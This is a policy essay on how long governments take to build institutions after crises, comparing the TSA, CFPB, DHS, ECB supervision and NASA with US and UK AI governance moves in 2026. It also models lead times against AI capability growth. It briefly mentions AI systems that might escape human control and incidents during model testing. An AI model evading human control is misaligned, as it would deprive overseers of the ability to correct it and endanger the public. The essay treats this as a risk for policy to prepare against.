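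The law creating the TSA passed the fastest. Before the September 11 attacks, airlines hired private companies to search passengers. Congress gave the new agency a year to replace those companies' staff with federal employees, and the agency met the deadline by hiring more than 50,000 people.

The CFPB regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Republican senators refused to confirm a director, so the bureau opened without one and could not yet use its new powers over nonbank lenders. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director without the Senate's approval in January 2012, and the bureau announced its first penalty, against Capital One, that July.

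The ECB's 28 months look quick partly because the count begins when euro-area leaders decided to act, four years into a banking crisis. Counting from the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the starting point used for the CFPB, gives 73 months.

### What speed cost

The TSA hired a contractor, NCS Pearson, to recruit its screeners. The contract's cost rose from $104 million to about $741 million in less than a year, partly because the agency decided it needed far more people. Federal auditors later questioned about $300 million of the spending.

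To meet the deadline, the TSA let many screeners start work before it had finished checking their backgrounds. By the middle of 2003 it had dismissed about 1,200 of them after finding problems, including criminal convictions. In April 2004, the inspector general of Homeland Security told Congress that federal screeners and the private ones still working at a few airports performed "equally poorly". By then the agency had had federal staff at the checkpoints for 17 months, but it was much less clearly operational if judged by how well they found weapons.

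In its rush, the TSA also put many of its luggage scanners in airport lobbies, where staff had to load them by hand, because building them into the conveyor systems would have taken too long. GAO reported in 2005 that, by the TSA's estimate, rebuilding the systems at nine airports to include the scanners would save the government $1.3 billion over seven years.

The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Because FEMA responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress restored some of its independence the following year. The department got its first clean audit of all its accounts in 2013, ten years after it opened.

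The problems the CFPB had to fix were mostly legal. In 2013 a federal court ruled against other appointments that Obama had made on the same day and in the same way as that of the bureau's director, Richard Cordray. After the Senate confirmed Cordray that summer, he formally reapproved what he had done since January 2012. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress had given the director too much protection against dismissal.

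The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, found in 2016 that the European Central Bank had set up its banking supervision quickly but had too few staff. National supervisors still led most of the inspections at banks' premises.

NASA shows the least damage, probably because it was mostly an existing agency with a new name. Several of its early probes failed, but rockets often failed in 1958, regardless of who launched them.

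### What the fast cases had

Four of the five institutions drew on existing staff. NASA absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, with about 8,000 employees and three large laboratories. The CFPB took people from the older banking regulators, and the ECB relied on national regulators. The TSA had to hire nearly everyone, which it could do quickly because a screener needed a high-school education, 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of training on the job. It also spent as much as it needed to meet the deadline.

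Somebody had usually drawn up a plan before the crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency like the CFPB in 2007, a year before Lehman failed. A commission on national security recommended a homeland security agency in February 2001, seven months before the September 11 attacks. The EU's treaties had allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks since the 1990s, so no treaty change was needed. An expert group advised against using that clause in 2009, but leaders later changed their minds and used it.

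The tasks were also familiar. Bank supervisors knew how to examine a bank's loans, and airports had been searching passengers since the 1970s. Rocketry was newer, but the armed forces had been building missiles for years.

Agreement on the threat mattered most to how quickly each law passed. The Senate passed its version of the airport security law by 100 votes to 0, a month after the attacks. The two chambers then took another five weeks to settle whether the screeners should be federal employees. The law that created the CFPB took 20 months longer than the airport security law, and passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39 after a long fight with banks and most Republicans.

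Agreement can also produce a poorly designed institution. Few politicians wanted to oppose a Department of Homeland Security in the autumn of 2002, and getting its merger of 22 agencies to work took far longer than passing the law that created it.

### Crises that built nothing

These five are well known because they exist, so they are a biased sample. In September 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal data of about 147 million Americans. Four months later, two senators introduced a bill to create an office that would inspect the security of such companies. The bill lapsed in January 2019, and a second version lapsed two years later. Within nine months of the disclosure, Congress did pass a narrow measure that made it free for people to freeze their credit files.

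After a passenger jet exploded near New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and Congress told the aviation regulator to certify the companies that screened airport passengers. The regulator had still not issued the final rule on 11 September 2001, 62 months after the explosion. By then, investigators had blamed a fault in a fuel tank, which removed much of the urgency.

Looking only at crises that produced institutions overstates the chance of having a working institution soon after a crisis. Suppose half of all serious crises lead to a new institution, and half of those institutions are working within two years. A government that relies on a crisis to prompt a new institution then has a one-in-four chance of having a working one two years after the crisis, while looking only at the crises that produced institutions would suggest a chance of one in two.

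### The American response in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at attacking computer networks, on 7 April 2026. New frontier models prompted the White House to reconsider its position, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. President Trump refused to sign an AI order on 21 May because he feared it could help China in the AI race, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). On 2 June he signed an order that made reviews by federal cybersecurity agencies optional, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains.

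Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* says that officials had reportedly argued for months before the signing, so some of the preparation may predate Mythos Preview. Agencies had until 1 August to design the details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

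They finished almost on time. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reports that on 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe it. That was 118 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a much shorter time than in any of the five historical cases. Many details were still confidential later that week, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026), so outsiders could not judge what the agencies had built. Some reviews were probably happening by September, when the White House asked companies to hold new models back from British testers.

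Within days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in late July, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of very expensive models to be able to slow or shut them down, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Passing a bill is harder than introducing one, and this one will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

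The White House acted on 29 September, about two months after the disclosure, with an executive order and an agreement with AI companies. *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) describes the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. The order presumably explains the latest name of the government's testing centre, but the change in terminology does not help anyone examine AI models.

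The accord has more substance. Companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so the accord was quick to agree but changes less. At the same event, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

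On 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to Gold (2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027, more than six months after OpenAI's disclosure.

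The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders had told companies within its first two weeks that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but a senior defence official still had to build the system through which companies would warn the government of security breaches and similar problems.

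The European Union had the same difficulty getting information, although its law already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the July incident from a company blog, The Next Web reports. The AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get access to Mythos Preview and some other models. Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos Preview promptly because it already had staff, tests and an arrangement with Anthropic.

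### The British response in October

On 12 October the British government announced measures against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mostly describes intentions. Ministers would consider how companies should report serious incidents and near misses, explore changes to a cybersecurity bill, and work out how to respond to an emergency involving AI agents. The announcement also reports that AI models had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems in two pilot projects, and that the AI Security Institute was already testing the latest models.

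A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece by Smith (2026), describes a new clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. These accounts are compatible, because the government could seek broad powers in order to investigate and prevent security incidents.

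If the broader reading is right, the clause would give Britain powers that it has discussed since 2024 without publishing an AI bill. The government could move this fast because it had introduced the cybersecurity bill in November 2025, before any of these incidents, and Parliament was still considering it. The EU and California have used the same shortcut. But on 24 November MPs were still considering changes made by the House of Lords, and four days later the bill had not finished its passage, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Once the bill passes, the government still has to consult industry and write secondary legislation before the AI provisions can take full effect.

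On 24 October, besides expanding the AI Security Institute, HM Treasury announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in important infrastructure, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". Another £165 million is for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million more, largely as free use of their models. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), which gives no opening date and does not yet give details of the lab's scientific advisory committee. If the lab takes nine months from announcement to useful work, as the British AI taskforce did, it will reach that point in late July 2027. It will probably take longer, because the taskforce could use its parent department's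 offices and payroll, whereas the lab has to be set up as a separate organisation.

The table gives the last known position of each main measure.

| Measure | Date | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| US framework for reviewing new models | Ordered 2 June, final by 3 August | Contents not public on 10 September |
| US industry accord | 29 September | Voluntary promises |
| US system for reporting incidents | Assigned by 16 October | Still to be built |
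| British powers over AI incidents | Proposed 19 October | Bill still in Parliament on 28 November |
| British AI Biosecurity Lab | 24 October | Money promised, no opening date |
| British vulnerability centre | 24 October | Money promised |
| British pilots using AI to defend government systems | Before 12 October | More than 1,000 weaknesses fixed |

The pilots also suit the kind of attacks seen in the autumn. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen attacks using AI rise markedly since September, but thought that ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Existing security teams know how to find and fix weaknesses, and AI can help them do it faster.

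### Whether AI meets the conditions

Of the four things the historical cases had, plans are the one that AI governance now has fairly securely. California and New York have written frontier AI laws, Congress has several drafts, and the EU has a complete system that other countries could copy in part. A government that decided to act after a disaster could start from these.

Agreement on the threat is weaker, particularly in Washington. On the day he announced the accord, Trump said he would never "stifle the growth" of AI and called its development a race with China that would have no second place. Yet Rugaber and colleagues report that the two governments had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Even an administration opposed to most regulation has therefore accepted that some incidents need preparation.

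This condition could change overnight. The July incident alarmed experts but killed nobody. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI called it a clear warning shot and said "we got lucky this time". Governments responded much as they often do to a near miss, so their response is a poor guide to what they would do after an AI disaster with many deaths. Such a disaster might produce a vote like the one on airport security.

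Security teams know how to repair a vulnerable network, but there is no agreed way to show that a highly capable model will stay under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the signing of the accord that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". A new agency with full legal powers would have to take part in research on how to show that a model will stay under control before it could reliably enforce a rule based on that research.

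Staff may be the hardest condition to meet. Britain has a testing institute that can expand, whereas the American centre has lost people and has no permanent director. Extra money after a disaster would not quickly solve a staff shortage. The TSA could train a screener in 100 hours and hired more than 50,000 people within a year, but the British AI institute took 26 months to build a technical staff of about 90.

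## What the durations imply about when to start

Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next ten years, and working governance is equally likely to take 24, 39 or 63 months to build. A government that starts today then has a 35% chance of finishing too late, and one that starts in two years has a 55% chance. Past laws and institutions provide some basis for the three lead times, but no basis for predicting when the danger will arrive, or whether it will.

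### Capacity first, detailed rules later

In April 2026, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock set out the fullest recent version of the lead-time argument. They want governments to hold back on detailed AI rules while building the ability to regulate AI well. They call this strategy "radical optionality", and it rests on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
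2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to handle them.
3. Because it would have military as well as civilian uses, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for this, so they cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

They would hold back on detailed rules because of the second assumption, but prepare now because of the fourth. They recommend requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, securing AI companies against theft, and hiring more experts than current rules require. A "reserve corps" from the private sector could advise in an emergency. They would spend almost any amount of public money on this, because even a 5% chance of helping with such a large change would justify the cost.

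They give little evidence for the fourth assumption. They say recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers takes years, but cite no measured durations. The record partly supports them. Britain needed more than two years to build a large technical staff. But its taskforce was testing unreleased models after nine months, so a government can build a useful part of this capacity in under a year.

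Unlimited money would also help less than they imply, because the AI Office would still have to hire from the same pool of European specialists.

### Two warnings from 2024

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, argues that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Unlike Winter and Bullock, it calls for strict requirements, written in advance, that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed.

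Automatic triggers would save a government from legislating in a hurry. They would work only if someone could tell when a model had reached the trigger, and the paper warned that tests could not reliably rule out a dangerous capability. It therefore called for developers to have to show that their models were safe. This would reduce the government's work, but the government would still need experts to judge what developers submitted.

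In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in April 2026. By then California and New York had passed transparency laws, but the EU could not yet enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and Congress had passed no comparable law.

Anthropic also recalled warning a year earlier that models might pose real cyber and weapons risks within two to three years. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, within both periods. The forecast has held up well on cyber risks, but the evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less conclusive. Anthropic could see its own unreleased work and built the model that confirmed its warning, so its success is weak evidence of how well outsiders can predict such dates.

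In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that detailed legislation drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless requirements and missed the most serious risks. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws first. He now wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release, and worried that the first policy steps were at least a year behind the technology. If Congress had begun work on such a law that month and taken as long as the EU did with the AI Act, the law would enter into force in September 2029.

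### The chance of being too late

In the model, as before, L is the lead time, T is when the danger arrives and w is the wait. A government is too late if T comes before w + L.

The three lead times have rough counterparts in the EU. The AI Office took about 24 months to reach its planned size. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and 63 months from proposal to the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The model gives each lead time an equal probability, so the average is 42 months. T is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 120 months.

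For any one lead time, the chance of being late is the share of the 120 months that falls before w + L. Averaging over the three lead times gives:

(w + 42) ÷ 120

This is 42 ÷ 120, or 35%, for a government that starts now, and 66 ÷ 120, or 55%, for one that starts in 24 months. Each month of waiting adds about 0.8 percentage points. The formula holds for waits of up to 57 months, after which the longest lead time would run past month 120.

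The next table changes only the assumption about arrival.

| When the danger arrives | Late if started now | Late if started in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 35% | 55% |
| Within 30 years | 12% | 18% |
| Within 10 years or never, with equal chance | 18% | 28% |
| In 20 years exactly | 0% | 0% |
| Within 2 years | 100% | 100% |

If the danger is 20 years away, a two-year delay does no harm, and starting early means paying for an institution that has to survive until it is needed. If the danger is less than two years away, none of the three lead times is short enough.

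Some forecasters expect something close to that last case. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep. Such a system might not be dangerous in itself, but it could bring dangerous ones much sooner. A government that believed this forecast would see little use in a law that takes 39 months. It could still start a testing body, which took Britain nine months, or pass a disclosure law like California's, which took 11.

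### Waiting for a warning

Suppose a government waits for a clear warning, which then halves the time needed for whatever work remains. This assumption is fairly generous, because it cuts the average lead time to 21 months, and of the five institutions built after famous crises, only NASA and the airport security agency were doing their main job that soon.

The table compares a government that waits for the warning with one that starts now and speeds up when the warning comes. If the danger is so close that the warning has already come, both governments start today at the faster pace.

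| Warning comes before the danger by | Late if started now | Late if it waits for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 100% |
| 12 months | 25% | 70% |
| 24 months | 20% | 42% |
| 32 months | 18% | 18% |

Waiting for a warning before starting does no harm if the warning comes 32 months before the danger, but leaves far too little time if it comes only six months before. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that became public in July 2026 may have been such a warning, but nobody knows how soon a more serious danger might follow.

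The model treats a government that is one month late like one that is five years late, although a half-built institution is usually better than none. It also assumes that L and T are unrelated, but fast AI progress could shorten both by bringing the danger closer and alarming legislators.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

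At that rate, the horizon would double almost 11 times, growing about 1,800-fold, in the 39 months the AI Act took to enter into force. It would grow less than sixfold in the nine months before Britain began testing unreleased models.

AI progress was slower while the EU was writing the Act. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that AI time horizons doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it covered, and about every 131 days from 2023 onwards. At the slower rate, they would double about six times in 39 months, a nearly 70-fold increase.

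The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

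It is harder to say what a doubling in time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 1,800-fold increase in time horizon does not mean that AI has become 1,800 times more capable or dangerous.

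Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier to train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's update included some tasks of that kind. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

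AI also seems to do worse in real workplaces than METR's measure suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on that measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means that real use lags the estimates by about 18 months, less than half the time the AI Act took. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real figure is growing much more slowly than the estimates, which would make the lag longer and still increasing.

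Meanwhile, AI may be speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues base their forecast on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They report its central estimate as progress at about twice Anthropic's historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this estimate well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

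Legislators do not have to rewrite a law each time a model improves. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model with a 27-hour horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. The comparison matters more for thresholds, tests and technical standards, because these depend on what models can do at a particular time.

### Whether the durations only show a lack of urgency

Critics can object that governments have taken years over AI because they were in no hurry, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Canada's work on its bill had long gaps, while the EU took only seven months to amend the AI Act when a deadline was close.

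Urgency shortens some stages much more than others. A legislature can vote within days of a disaster, but the EU's standard on quality management took 37 months to write even though its deadline had passed. Britain's institute had the support of successive prime ministers but still grew by only three or four technical staff a month.

The objection also matters less to a government considering an early start. It would be acting before an emergency, when there is little urgency, so ordinary durations are the right ones to use. They may even be too short, because averages of completed laws leave out bills that died or are still pending.

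### Rules that missed their target

Early rules can be finished on time and still be wrong, as the AI Act might have been if the EU had passed its 2021 draft unchanged. Winter and Bullock add an American example. Congress passed a law regulating home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

Their best AI example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, about four months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Although that figure excludes earlier research, the law would have needed changing within months.

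One proposal would let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition as technology changes. This may not be much faster in Washington, where federal rules can also take years, while California's legislature passed SB 53 in eight months. An agency can keep up only if the law also lets it make changes quickly, which leaves the public less time to comment.

An agency may also be unable to change part of a law. The AI Office has some discretion over which models count as carrying systemic risk, but the AI Act itself applies its rules to models rather than companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one with its own legal duties.

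### The price of an early warning

Leicht thinks AI safety campaigners damaged their own cause by seeking binding rules in 2023 and 2024. To justify strict rules on future AI, they had to describe frightening scenarios. Their written warnings were usually careful, but politicians remembered the worst cases, and when those cases did not happen, later warnings became less believable. In his example, some officials came to see AI-designed pathogens as a more urgent problem than the evidence then justified.

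Early rules also have a political disadvantage, because companies bear the costs at once and nobody sees the benefit until a danger arrives. Opponents organise against the rules and stay organised. Leicht expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective next time. Less than a year later, California passed SB 53, so he was wrong about the outcome, though the new law was much weaker.

He would have used that first period of political interest to found, fund and protect AI safety institutes, which met far less resistance. He admits that his case is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because there may then be no better moment to legislate. Institutes are also vulnerable to politics, and the American centre has lost several directors since he wrote.

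Winter and Bullock's approach avoids part of this problem, because a government can hire testers on the grounds that it doesn't know what is coming, without persuading anyone that a disaster is near.

### Slow adoption and adaptation buffers

An AI capability does no harm until someone uses it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how fast AI affects society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that its spread in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

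If they are right, T is later than a chart of capabilities suggests. Hospitals and banks do adopt technology slowly, but criminals can adopt it faster because they don't need regulatory approval or staff training. AI-assisted cyberattacks rose markedly within months of the release of new models in the spring.

Kapoor and colleagues do not recommend waiting. They think institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI. Such reforms also take time to put in place.

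Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes more exactly how much time there is. When a model first gains a dangerous skill, only a few companies can afford to build one like it. The cost then falls quickly, and in as little as a couple of years a model with the same skill can run on a powerful home computer. Toner calls the period between the first such model and widespread access an adaptation buffer. During this period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen defences against it.

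Her examples include helping power and water companies improve their cybersecurity, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

In the model, a buffer of B months moves the deadline from T to T + B. If B is 24, the chance of being late falls from 35% to 15% for a government that starts now, and from 55% to 35% for one that waits two years. A two-year buffer therefore exactly offsets a two-year delay.

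The real buffer may be shorter, because the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was only about eight months behind the leading American models when the American centre tested it. If others catch up on dangerous skills as quickly, the chance that a government starting now will be late falls only to 28%. Britain took longer than eight months to set up its first tests, so a government would need people and plans in place before the buffer began.

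To lengthen it, Toner suggests that developers delay the open release of dangerous capabilities and that testers detect them earlier. She opposes trying to keep models with these capabilities out of everyone else's hands indefinitely, because governments would need increasingly invasive surveillance as the necessary computers became cheaper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although governments could at least track enriched uranium.

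Toner says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. If a system escaped, the first dangerous model could do harm before anyone copied it. The incidents that came to light in July happened while developers were still testing their models, so there was no buffer.

### Why the case is stronger for staff and tests

If everything must be ready by the same date, lead times alone would favour starting with the rules, because the EU's rules took much longer than Britain's tests. Winter and Bullock reach the opposite conclusion because of their second assumption, that nobody knows what the danger will look like. Starting the rules early helps only if they will still be useful when they are finished.

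| | Staff and testing | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 9 months to first tests (UK) | 39 months to entry into force (EU) |
| If the danger differs from what people expected | Most skills and software still help | Legislators may have to rewrite the rules |
| If the danger never arrives | Public money wasted | Companies have also paid to comply |
| While waiting for the danger | Staff leave and tests become too easy | Thresholds go out of date |

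Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 59 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the EU could not enforce its rules on such models for almost another four months. The British taskforce began two years after the proposal, and its successor published test results for the model within two weeks of the announcement. Comparing the two on speed makes the British approach look slightly better than it is, because the institute has no power to act on what it finds.

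Some legal work is also worth starting early, particularly work that does not depend on knowing the exact danger. This includes giving a public body its powers, requiring companies to disclose what they know, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures can take years to pass, and later rules can build on them, as China's rules on generative AI built on its existing registry. Detailed thresholds and test methods can wait longer. But a government that waits until the danger is clear will still have to write them, and technical standards have been the slowest part of the EU's rules.

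Greater capacity has its own risks. Libertarians worry that a government with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Bullock admits he cannot promise that it won't. He and Winter rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all their recommendations but is less reassured, because a determined government can make a power much more forceful than intended.

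### The separate premise about danger

A measured lead time cannot show that there is anything to prepare for. Winter and Bullock say openly that justifying their first assumption, the possibility of transformative AI within ten years, is beyond the scope of their essay. If p is the chance that the danger arrives within ten years, and it otherwise comes too late to matter, the chance of being caught unprepared becomes:

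p × (w + 42) ÷ 120

Someone who puts p at zero has no reason to start, however long laws take.

The premise is easier to assess one danger at a time. Anyone sceptical about the danger of cyberattacks now has to explain the test results for Mythos Preview. For biological weapons, there is evidence that AI helps people plan laboratory work, though that is some way short of building one. Amodei believes serious biological risks may come soon and loss of control may follow soon after, but this is a forecast. Each danger has its own T, so a government can be late for one and early for another.

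A government does not need to be confident to justify a modest start. If p is 10%, waiting two years adds two percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. Spending £100 million to avoid that increase, as much as Britain gave its taskforce, breaks even if being ready in time would prevent £5 billion of harm. If p is 1%, it would have to prevent £50 billion. For detailed rules, the calculation must also include what companies spend on complying, even with requirements that turn out to be useless.
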